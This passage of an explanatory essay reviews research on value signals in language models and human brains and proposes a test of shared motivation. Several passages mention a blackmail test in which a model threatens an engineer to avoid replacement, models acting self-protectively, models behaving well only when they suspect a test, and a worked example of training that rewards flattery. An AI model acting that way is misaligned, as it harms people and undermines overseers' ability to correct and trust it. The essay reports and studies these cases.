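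This direction, the value axis, behaves like confidence. On mathematics competition problems, the signal was higher when the model wrote that its answer was correct, and it dropped just before the model wrote something like "Wait" and changed course. Steering the model towards high value made these reversals rarer, and steering it towards low value made them more common.

The researchers then gave 50 copies of the model a trivial preference, training each to pick one word, such as "accordion", from a short list. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a preferred answer more probable relative to a rejected one. After training, the copies picked their word 88 per cent of the time, up from 27 per cent. The share of trials in which the value signal peaked on that word rose from 21 per cent, about chance, to 36.2 per cent. This change in the signal was a side effect, since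 the training concerned only which word to pick.

The preference also affected coding, an unrelated task. When the researchers told the copies to use their preferred word in function and variable names, the copies wrote shorter programs with fewer comments, as the original model did when steered towards high value. Copies trained to avoid a word wrote longer programs with more comments when they had to use it.

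Yet the value axis doesn't seem to have caused the copies' choices, because they picked the preferred word far more often than the signal peaked on it. Steering an option's value in the user's list also didn't make the original model choose that option more often. Steering along a second direction, the boundary axis, raised the rate from 37.7 to 44.1 per cent. This axis contrasts the paragraph written after the first +1 with the paragraph that earned that +1. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the boundary axis represents how likely something is to win approval, and that the value axis represents the model's confidence in what it is already doing.

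Confidence is compatible with any goal, so the value axis could work in much the same way in a model that pursues what people want and in one that pursues the opposite. The researchers also studied mainly one small model, and they note that there are many reasonable ways to construct such an axis.

### Units that predict a correct answer

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) report "value neurons" and "dopamine neurons", names taken from research on the brain's reward system. A neuron here is one of the numbers that make up a layer's activations. The reward is 1 if the model's final answer to a problem is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

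To find the value neurons, the researchers trained a small network, called a probe, to predict this reward from the activations in one layer. The probe learned by the temporal-difference rule, with one step for each token. The researchers then ranked the probe's inputs by the size of their weights and removed the lowest-ranked. The predictions barely got worse, even when fewer than 1 per cent of the inputs were left. These remaining inputs are the value neurons.

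The predictions are modest, however. The researchers scored them by how often the probe ranked a problem the model would solve above one it wouldn't, so guessing scores 0.5. Before the model had written anything, the value neurons scored 0.67 on average across four models and two tests, compared with 0.62 for the length of the question alone. At the end of the model's response, the value neurons mostly scored above 0.8.

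The dopamine neurons are supposed to signal prediction errors. To measure these errors, the researchers divided each answer into paragraphs and had the model finish the answer several times from each break. They used the share of correct endings as the value at that point. If 3 out of 10 endings are correct before a paragraph and 8 out of 10 are correct after it, the prediction error for that paragraph, with no discounting, is 0.8 − 0.3, or +0.5. The researchers then trained a second probe to predict these errors, using only paragraphs where the error was above 0.3 or below −0.3. Again, a small set of inputs was enough.

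Xu and colleagues also tested a 7-billion-weight Qwen model without its value neurons. They set the top 1 per cent in one layer to zero and measured the model's accuracy on five tests.

| Test | What it requires | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Reasoning | 75.2% | 37.0% |
| GSM8K | Reasoning | 93.0% | 52.8% |
| ARC | Reasoning | 82.2% | 66.2% |
| PopQA | Recalling facts | 42.6% | 46.2% |
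| EntityQuestions | Recalling facts | 27.2% | 24.2% |

Removing the same number of randomly chosen neurons from this layer made no such difference on MATH500. Xu and colleagues nevertheless call the causal evidence preliminary. Some of the neurons they removed may have unusually large activations, so setting them to zero would disrupt the model for reasons unrelated to reward. Long chains of reasoning can also go wrong at more points than recalling a fact can, so general damage might show up mainly on the reasoning tests.

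Even if these neurons do what the researchers think, the analogy with dopamine is limited. Dopamine neurons in a thirsty monkey respond to juice, which the monkey will work for. The researchers defined the model's reward with an answer key, but the model gets nothing for a correct answer during testing. Its weights are also fixed then, so it can't learn from prediction errors. Some of the models were rewarded for correct answers in earlier training, so for them the answer key matches something that once shaped their behaviour. But a probe that had to predict wrong answers could use the same neurons, because the probability of a wrong answer is 1 minus the probability of a correct one.

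A further experiment shows that models don't fully use the information in their activations about which next step is better. At each paragraph break, the model wrote four possible continuations, and a separate program kept the one that the prediction-error probe scored highest. Accuracy on MATH500 averaged 72.3 per cent across three models, compared with 66.1 per cent when the program picked at random.

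### Gains, losses and reported feelings

Money is convenient for comparing models with people because economists have measured human attitudes to it so often. People usually dislike losing an amount more than they like winning it. Prospect theory, a standard account of such choices, represents this with a loss-aversion parameter λ. A gain of x has a value of x^α, and a loss of x has a value of −λx^α, where α is below 1 if each extra pound matters less than the last. Suppose α is 1 and someone is offered a coin toss in which they could lose £10. With a λ of 2.25, a classic estimate for people, they would accept only if they could win more than £22.50, compared with more than £10 if λ were 1.

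Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, gave nine post-trained models choices between a sure amount and a 50:50 gamble, with stakes of up to £12. Estimates of λ, the loss-aversion coefficient, ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, compared with 2.25 and 1.96 for people. Five models followed expected value closely, taking the gamble on at least 94 per cent of the trials in which it was worth more on average. When the gamble and the sure amount were worth the same, most models took the sure amount, as a cautious person would.

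The researchers also asked each model how it would feel about winning or losing each amount, on a scale from −50 to +50. When the models rated one outcome at a time, most rated gains more intensely than equal losses. Google's Gemini 3 Flash rated wins of £6 to £12 near +50, but losses of the same size only about −25. People who did the same task in an earlier study rated gains and losses about equally.

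The ratings also depended heavily on whether the amounts were rated separately or together. Rated alone, even small amounts often got ratings near the end of the scale. When two of the models rated all the amounts together, their ratings became almost proportional to the money, and the preference for gains disappeared in one model and slightly reversed in the other.

A model's reported feelings didn't reliably explain its choices better than the amounts of money did. Marks and Vollberg warn against concluding that feelings and choices come from separate values inside the models. A choice always involves comparing outcomes, and the ratings also lost most of their asymmetry when the models could compare outcomes. The firmer conclusion is that asking a model how it feels about an outcome is a poor way to predict its choice.

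A base version of Llama 3.1 405B also rated gains more intensely than losses, so post-training probably isn't the only cause. The researchers suggest that the pattern could come from language itself, because positive emotion words are more common than negative ones, even though bad events tend to affect people more than good ones. If so, the model has learned how people talk about gains and losses, which differs from how they react to them. This evidence is preliminary because it comes from one base model tested with slightly different prompts.

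The models may also have no reason to care about hypothetical pounds they can't spend. Their low loss aversion is evidence that learning from text doesn't automatically give a model a well-documented human attitude, but it doesn't show how they would treat losses of something they do pursue.

### Attitudes to risk

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested twelve models on choices between investments. In a typical choice, one option has an expected return of 5 per cent with a standard deviation of 10 per cent, and the other has an expected return of 12 per cent with a standard deviation of 20 per cent. The model answers with a single letter.

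Such choices show how risk averse a model is. Suppose an option's value is its expected return minus k times its variance. The options are then worth 5 − 100k and 12 − 400k, so a model that chooses the safer one must have a k above 7/300, or about 0.023. Many choices between options with different returns and risks narrow down k. All twelve models were risk averse, as most people are, but the degree varied by the company that made them.

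The models' preferences were coherent in several ways. A model that ranked A above B and B above C almost always ranked A above C, and the models almost never chose an option that was worse in both return and risk. The rankings were also fairly stable, but moving an option to another position in the list or adding a third, clearly worse option could change how strongly a model favoured one option over another.

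Buchanan and Foster prove that the way a language model generates its next word has the same form as a standard economic model of choice. The model gives each possible token a score u, and the probability of token i is

exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(uⱼ/τ)

where the sum is over all tokens and the temperature τ sets how random the output is. If A's score is 1 higher than B's and no other token is likely, the model picks A 73 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88 per cent of the time at 0.5. Economists use the same formula for a person with noisy preferences, with u as the utility of each option.

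This equivalence holds for every word a language model produces. When GPT-2 predicted "monkeys" in the podcast story, the word had a high utility in this sense, but that doesn't mean GPT-2 wanted monkeys. Buchanan and Foster have stronger evidence for real preferences than the formula alone, since the choices stay consistent across many menus.

They also trained an open model to have specific attitudes to risk, and its choices matched the targets closely. The same base of knowledge could therefore support different attitudes to risk, depending on later training, as we would expect from Bostrom's orthogonality thesis.

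### Values in reward models

In their accounts of motivation, Byrnes and Millidge separate learned concepts from the reward that attaches value to them. This separation is less clean in language models because the reward often comes from a reward model, which usually starts as a language model. Developers train the reward model on people's comparisons of answers, then use it to score a language model's answers during post-training.

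In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), Christian, Thompson and colleagues studied ten reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They gave each one questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every token in its vocabulary as an answer. A Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and a Llama-based one gave them to "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same human preference data. More generally, Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement higher than Gemma-based ones did, and words about relationships lower.

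The researchers found the same difference in the probabilities that the pretrained Llama and Gemma models gave these words. The difference remained when the researchers trained their own reward models from both families with identical data and settings.

This is some of the best evidence that a model can acquire values from pretraining, because those values remain in the signal that is supposed to represent what people want. But the two families both learned from large amounts of human text and still ended up with different priorities. Both are recognisably human, so training on human writing seems to allow a range of values.

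### The model's motives or a character's

The best evidence that models get human-like motives from text comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sofroniew and colleagues gave the base and post-trained versions the same 64 activities, and the two versions' preferences were highly correlated. The main exceptions were misaligned and unsafe activities, which the post-trained model consistently preferred less. Most of the ranking therefore existed before anyone rewarded the model for its answers. Emotion concepts that the model had probably learned from text also affected its choices, including whether it harmed someone to protect itself.

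Alternatively, the model may be predicting what a particular character would choose, as Yudkowsky's actress or janus's simulator would. When the researchers asked the base model about being retired, it described itself as an AI assistant made by Anthropic to be helpful, harmless and honest. It could evidently already represent such an assistant, so its preferences may be predictions of what that assistant would say. The emotion vectors also fit this reading, since the model uses the same ones for any speaker.

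Sofroniew and colleagues think it would be a mistake to dismiss the emotion vectors as "just" character simulation. A post-trained model works by playing the assistant, so whatever motivates the assistant also determines what the model does. This is a good argument about behaviour. If an assistant with access to real email sends a threat, it makes no difference to the recipient whether the motive belongs to the model or to a character.

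One way to tell the two readings apart, as with base models, is to change the character in the prompt and check whether the model's preferences change too.

In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) collected answers from Qwen and Llama models to real users' questions, both without special instructions and with a prompt to prioritise one of ten basic human values, such as tradition or power. In each condition, they compared the activations for answers that expressed a value with those for answers that didn't. This gave two directions for every value, one from each condition. Steering along either direction made the models express that value more.

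The two directions partly overlapped. The part found only without instructions made the wording of answers more varied, while the part found only with instructions made the models more obedient in general and even affected jailbreaking (getting a model to bypass its safety training). So a model expresses its default values partly through the machinery it uses to adopt values on request, but they aren't simply one more instruction that it follows. Han and colleagues measured what the models expressed in questionnaires and written answers, so their results can't show which values a model would follow if acting on its default ones meant giving something up.

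Even if a model's motives are its own and came from human writing, they may not be ones people want it to share. In the blackmail test, Alex's wish to avoid being replaced is easy to understand, and human writing is full of people who do desperate things to keep their position. Kyle's wish to protect his marriage is just as human. A model that had acquired a human-like motive for self-preservation would have a reason to threaten Kyle. If it did, a motive it shared with people would have led it to act against his wishes.

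## How shared motivation could be measured

Researchers have measured value signals and choices in people and, separately, in language models. No published study seems to have given people and models the same options and compared the value signals behind their choices, partly because very few suitable brain recordings exist.

### Why the data are scarce

*Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) discusses brain functions that shape behaviour but are hard to infer from behaviour alone. Motivation fits this description well. If one person stays late at the office to finish the work and another stays to avoid going home, their recorded hours would look the same.

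Mineault and colleagues surveyed 21 datasets in which researchers had scanned people intensively, and sorted the tasks by how well AI systems already handle the abilities involved. Most of the tasks tested vision or language, which AI systems handle best. In the scheme they used, "motivational drives" are among the abilities that AI research has rarely explored. Neuroscientists study such functions, but mostly in small, short experiments that test a single hypothesis.

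Mineault's team proposes recording brain activity and behaviour together on a large scale, so that AI systems can learn from the data. They suggest about 500 hours as a first target, because researchers have widely reused neuroscience datasets of roughly that size. Their list of six abilities to record includes emotional intelligence but not motivation.

Signals from the ventral striatum are also hard to measure, because it lies deep in the brain and electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG) barely detect it. According to *From surface to depth* (Herzog, Vähäsarja and colleagues, 2026), this is partly because its neurons don't point towards the skull, so their signals don't add up well. Herzog's team trained a deep network to predict fMRI activity in the ventral striatum from EEG recorded at the same time, while 19 men gambled for points. The network's predictions correlated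 with the real activity at 0.323, compared with 0.213 for a linear model. The network therefore explained only about a tenth of the variance, and its training data seem to have included other recordings of the same men, so predictions for a new person might be worse.

fMRI reaches the whole brain, but averaging nearby voxels can erase a value signal. Funahashi (2017), in *The 13th Annual Asia Pacific Conference on Vision, 2017*, reports recordings of 188 neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys whose preferences among 50 pictures he had measured. Of the 65 neurons that responded to some pictures more than others, a third followed the animals' preferences. Some fired more for preferred pictures and others fired less, so their average could show no preference at all.

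In *Multivariate Neural Representations of Value during Reward Anticipation and Consummation*, Yan, Su and colleagues (2016) showed participants how much money they could win or lose, then had them wait before quickly pressing a button. The standard analysis found no effect of the amount, or of winning versus losing, in orbitofrontal cortex. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) found both effects in the pattern across voxels, but only after participants learned the result. While they waited, the evidence for either effect was only suggestive. This is a problem for studying motivation, because people want the money most clearly before they know whether they have it.

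### A proposal to train models on value signals

Donoso (2026), in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, proposes recording value signals for a different purpose. Donoso, who works at a neurotechnology company, suggests adding them to the reward that shapes a language model during post-training. The model would learn to maximise the average of

r(x, y) + αB(x, y) − β ln[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)]

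where x is a prompt and y is the model's answer. The term r is a score from a reward model trained on people's ratings, and B is a number taken from value-related activity in the brain of someone reading the answer. The logarithm compares the answer's probability under the model, π, with its probability under a reference model, π₀, and so discourages large changes. The weights α and β set how much the last two terms count. Another network could learn to predict B for answers that nobody has read in a scanner.

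Brain signals may well contain information that ratings miss. The review *Human's Intuitive Mental Models as a Source of Realistic Artificial Intelligence* describes a study in which activity in medial prefrontal cortex predicted changes in people's sunscreen use a week later 23 per cent more accurately than their stated attitudes and intentions did. But Donoso's paper is purely theoretical, and it reports that little research exists on training models with value signals.

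Training a model this way would also not necessarily make it want what the reader wants. Suppose α is 0.5 and a reader who wants to improve their poem asks for an opinion of it. Honest criticism gets a rating of 0.7 and a brain signal of −0.2, while flattery gets a rating of 0.5 and a brain signal of 0.6. Without the last term, the criticism scores 0.6 and the flattery 0.8. The model would learn to flatter because flattery produces a stronger brain signal, even though the reader rated the criticism higher.

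### Networks fitted to one person's taste in paintings

People's preferences also differ, so a network that predicts the average choice may not predict an individual's. In *Vision-to-value transformations in artificial neural networks and human brain*, Pham, Yoshimoto and colleagues (2021) made a separate network for each of 37 people. They trained VGG-16, an image-recognition network, to predict the auction prices of 38,059 artworks. In the scanner, each participant said what they would pay for each of 200 paintings, and the researchers adjusted a copy of the network to fit that person's prices.

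This adjustment raised the median correlation between the network's predictions and participants' own prices, for paintings it hadn't trained on, from 0.0016 to 0.35. When participants judged the same 80 artworks twice, about two hours apart, the two sets of judgments had a median correlation of 0.68. If each judgment is a stable taste plus an independent error, even a perfect prediction of someone's taste would have a correlation of only √0.68, or about 0.82, with one set of their judgments.

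Using RSA, Pham and colleagues found that the networks' final layer, which represents a painting's value, matched activity in regions including the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and lateral orbitofrontal cortex. This is one of the closest precedents for a test of shared motivation because it links a network's estimate of what a person values to that person's valuation circuitry.

Comparing networks with brains in this way still leaves gaps in measuring shared motivation. RSA can miss a reversal of preferences, so a network that priced the paintings in the opposite order might match just as well. One stage of training substantially changed which brain areas the networks matched but hardly improved their predictions, so the match doesn't closely follow how well a network predicts someone's taste. Comparing each network with other participants' brains would be a useful control. If it matched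 strangers as closely as the person whose prices it had learned, the match would not depend on individual taste. The networks also only estimated prices and never had to choose a painting or give anything up for one.

Iigaya, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *Neural mechanisms underlying the hierarchical construction of perceived aesthetic value*, scanned fewer people for longer. Six people each rated how much they liked 1,000 paintings, which at about 12 seconds per painting comes to roughly 20 hours in total. The researchers describe liking with a simple sum:

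vᵢ = Σ wⱼfᵢⱼ

Here vᵢ is how much someone likes painting i, fᵢⱼ is how strongly the painting has feature j, such as brightness or abstractness, and wⱼ is how much that person likes or dislikes the feature. Two people who see the same features in every painting but have opposite weights would rank the paintings in opposite orders. A test of shared motivation therefore has to measure w, whereas a brain score from visual cortex mostly reflects f.

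Brain responses to a picture's features are easy to confuse with responses to how much someone likes it. If someone likes bright paintings, any brain area that tracks brightness will seem to track liking. Iigaya and colleagues found that activity in medial prefrontal cortex still followed liking after they accounted for the pictures' features, but they think some value signals that others have reported in sensory areas may be responses to features. To separate the two, they suggest showing people the same pictures in contexts that change how much people value them.

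A network can contain information about what people like without being trained on preferences, as with the vision networks that could predict ratings of beauty. *Less is more* reports that networks trained only to categorise scenes and objects had fewer active units for pictures that people liked more. Untrained networks didn't show this pattern.

### A code for pleasantness that people partly share

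A model can be compared with a common human pattern of value only if people's brains represent value in similar ways. Chikazoe, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *Population coding of affect across stimuli, modalities and individuals*, found that they do, at least partly. They scanned people looking at complex scenes and sampling basic tastes, and found patterns of brain activity that varied continuously with how pleasant the experience was. Some areas had a code only for sights or only for tastes. The code in orbitofrontal cortex did not depend on the sense involved, and it was the only one that could classify how pleasant an experience was across participants.

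This kind of classification keeps the sign that a brain score loses, because it must correctly predict whether a new person finds something pleasant or unpleasant without refitting the weights to that person. But like other direct comparisons between people, it depends on their shared anatomy, so it doesn't carry over to a language model.

The evidence for a common code is mixed. *Representations of modality specific affective processing* (2014) found that brain activity distinguished pleasant from unpleasant within pictures and within sounds, but not across the two. The study analysed the whole brain during a task in which emotion was incidental, so it may have missed a code confined to one area. *Separable and integrated pleasantness coding for appetitive and aversive odors* (Sagar, Zelano and Kahnt, 2026) analysed responses to 160 odours from three people. Pleasant and unpleasant odours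 had separable codes in the amygdala and the piriform cortex, the main olfactory area, while the ventral prefrontal cortex combined them. This supports using prefrontal areas to measure value on a single scale.

People can also share a neural code for pleasure without sharing tastes. Neuroscience News' *Study Cracks How the Brain Processes Emotions* describes Chikazoe's patterns as "partly shared across people", but the same pattern could appear in one person eating liver and another eating chocolate. PsyPost's *Aesthetic appeal may have neurological link to contemplation and self assessment* describes a similar result for art. People disagreed about which paintings were most moving, but the paintings that moved them activated much the same brain regions. A shared code therefore makes it easier to measure what each person likes, but those measurements still have to be compared to find out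 whether people like the same things.

### Why choices alone don't settle the goal

Comparing only what people and models choose, without looking at the brain, may not show whether they share a motivation, because different goals can produce the same choices. Someone who walks to the library every day may go for the books, the heating or a particular librarian. We could learn which by seeing whether they still go when the heating breaks down or the librarian is on holiday.

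Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell made a more general version of this point in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), a paper on working out an agent's reward from its behaviour. If every outcome has a reward of zero, all behaviour is equally good, so a zero reward is consistent with anything the agent does. They suggested preferring rewards that are simple and that make the observed behaviour clearly better than the alternatives.

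Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that simplicity isn't enough to infer an agent's preferences from its behaviour if the agent might not act rationally. They treat behaviour as the result of a reward and a planner, the procedure that turns the reward into action. If we don't know the planner, several pairs of reward and planner can explain the same behaviour. For example, all three systems in this table choose tea.

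| Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the option with the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Tea |
| Takes the option with the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Tea |
| Always takes tea | 0 | 0 | Tea |

Explanations like the last two can be about as simple as the correct one. To choose between them, researchers have to make assumptions about how the agent plans. We make such assumptions about other people, for example that someone who pulls their hand off a hot stove dislikes being burned. We have less reason to trust these assumptions when we apply them to language models.

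Experiments can rule out some explanations. If the system always takes tea, making the tea undrinkable won't change its choice. A system that seeks the lower reward is harder to rule out, because with the signs of its rewards reversed, it behaves exactly like one that seeks the higher reward. But on the definition of motivation used here, it is motivated to get tea, and the minus sign is just an unusual way of writing this.

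Mistakes are a more serious problem for inferring motivation from choices. If someone who has promised to give up smoking lights a cigarette, they may have wanted the cigarette, or they may have wanted to stop and failed. We can't tell which from any list of their choices, and the same doubt applies when a model acts against its stated values.

### A design for the test

A direct test would combine choices with value signals and then change both. It would have six steps.

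1. **Offer the same options to people and the model.** The options should include things people disagree about, such as which of two charities gets £5, as well as things nearly everyone wants. People choose in a scanner, and the researchers carry out some of the choices so that choosing has consequences. Some pairs come up twice, to measure how consistent each person and the model are. Mineault and colleagues suggest using games such as Diplomacy to collect data on a large scale. A game would suit this purpose if players could choose their own aims as well as their moves.
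2. **Fit a value readout to each system's own choices.** For the model, the readout of option i is vᵢ = u·xᵢ, where xᵢ is the list of activations for that option and u is a list of weights. The researchers pick u so that the probability of choosing i over j is as close as possible to 1/(1 + e^(vⱼ − vᵢ)). They do the same for each person with activity in the valuation circuitry. This fixes the sign, because in both systems a higher readout means that the system is more likely to choose the option.
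3. **Compare the readouts on new options.** The researchers keep the weights fixed and correlate each person's readout with the model's. Because they don't refit anything, a model with opposite preferences should get a negative correlation. They also correlate pairs of people, to find out how much two strangers agree.
4. **Change what an option is worth without changing what it is.** A person can eat bananas until they no longer want one, or choose the same painting first for themselves and then as a present. A model can learn that a charity it favoured already has all the money it can use.
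5. **Change the value signal directly.** The researchers steer the model along u and check whether its choices change by the amount that the formula predicts. Steering has already shifted a model's stated preferences, but here they would also ask factual questions about the options, to check that the model hasn't simply misread them.
6. **Repeat everything on control models.** One copy of the model trains to choose what most participants prefer, and another trains on the same options to choose the opposite. The people who analyse the results don't know which copy is which.

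The fourth step has good evidence in people. *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* describes experiments in which people smelled banana or vanilla before and after eating their fill of one of the foods. Activity in the orbitofrontal cortex followed how rewarding the odour was, but activity in the piriform cortex didn't fall when the odour lost its appeal. So a test on the piriform cortex alone would have shown that people still recognised the banana but not that they no longer wanted it.

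The fifth step is much harder in people. Drugs that affect dopamine, brain stimulation and brain injuries can change value signals, but none of them can precisely change a single direction of activity. The human evidence would therefore remain mostly correlational, and the strongest causal evidence would come from the model.

Noise would make the correlations smaller, but with enough options their sign would still be detectable. Suppose a person's readout correlates at 0.4 with what they really value, and the model's correlates at 0.9 with what it really values. If the two value exactly the same things, and the errors are independent, the readouts should correlate at 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. If they value opposite things, the expected correlation is −0.36, and if their values are unrelated, it is 0. With 100 new options, the standard error of a correlation near 0 is about 0.1, so the experiment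 could tell these cases apart. With ten options, the standard error would be almost 0.4, which is too large to distinguish them.

### What each result would mean

The opposite-trained control tests whether the measure works. This copy should still be able to describe people's preferences correctly when asked. If it also correlates positively with people's readouts, the measure is detecting knowledge of human preferences, and its other results would not count as evidence of shared motivation. If the copy trained on people's preferences correlates positively and the opposite copy correlates negatively, the measure has passed its most important check. The researchers could also calculate ordinary brain scores for both copies, which would show for the first time how much those scores change when a model's preferences reverse.

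If the measure passes, the results for the original model would have different meanings depending on the other steps.

| Correlation with people on new options | Choices change when an option loses its worth | Steering changes choices as predicted | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Yes | Yes | The model shares people's motives over these options |
| Positive | Yes | No | The model chooses as people do, but the readout isn't what drives its choices |
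| Positive | No | Yes | The model favours certain kinds of option, more like a habit than a goal |
| Near zero | Yes | Yes | The model has goals, but they differ from people's |
| Negative | Yes | Yes | The model pursues roughly the opposite of what people want |

The result in the first row would support a claim only about the options and people tested. If the test options were all about food and charity, the result would be little evidence of whether the model would resist being replaced. The researchers could fit the readouts to some kinds of option, such as donations, and test them on others, such as keeping promises. If the correlation held for the new options, it would be better evidence of a general motive.

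The model's agreement with people could also be compared with people's agreement with each other. If two strangers' readouts correlate at 0.2 and the model's correlate with theirs at 0.2, the model shares their motives about as much as they share each other's. The model's correlation with individuals could be much higher than 0.2 if it matched the average person, since averaging removes individual quirks. A model could also correlate positively with one group of participants and negatively with another, which an average over everyone would hide.

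The researchers would also have to repeat the test with different characters in the prompt, to separate the model's own motives from a character's. Some motives would probably stay the same across characters and others would change, because post-trained models express some values by default and can adopt others on request.

### Descriptions and outcomes

The strongest objection to this design is that a text-only language model receives only the word "banana", never the fruit. A person who chooses juice will soon taste it, while the model's choice leads to more text or to nothing. Similar readouts might therefore show only that the model describes things as people do. The model also has no hunger to satisfy, so a food cannot lose its appeal that way.

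For food, pain and warmth, this objection seems right. Telling a model that it has just eaten six bananas changes only the text it is given, and any change in its choices might come from what it has learned about how people feel after eating that many. The test can't show that a text-only model shares a bodily motive, so including such options in the main comparison would be a mistake.

The objection is weaker for outcomes that both a person and a model can bring about. If the researchers send £5 to the charity that the model picks, the model's choice has the same effect as a person's. People also often choose outcomes that they will never experience. Someone writing a will, for example, chooses from descriptions, and no one doubts that they want their grandchildren to get the house. The will is good evidence because the person would act on that wish in other ways, such as by refusing a good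 offer for the house.

The model would need chances to pursue an outcome in different ways and to give something up for it. It could have a limited number of steps for a task it was trained to do well, and give up some of them to get the donation sent. If it gave up steps for the charity, stopped when it learned that the charity no longer needed money, and found another way to help when the first one failed, its choices would no longer depend on one description. A sceptic could still say that the model was playing a generous character. The model might also suspect a test, as Claude sometimes did in the blackmail scenario, and the results would be misleading if it behaved well only when it suspected one. Researchers could reduce this problem by hiding some of the choices inside ordinary work, but they would then have to find people doing the same kind of work to compare the model with.
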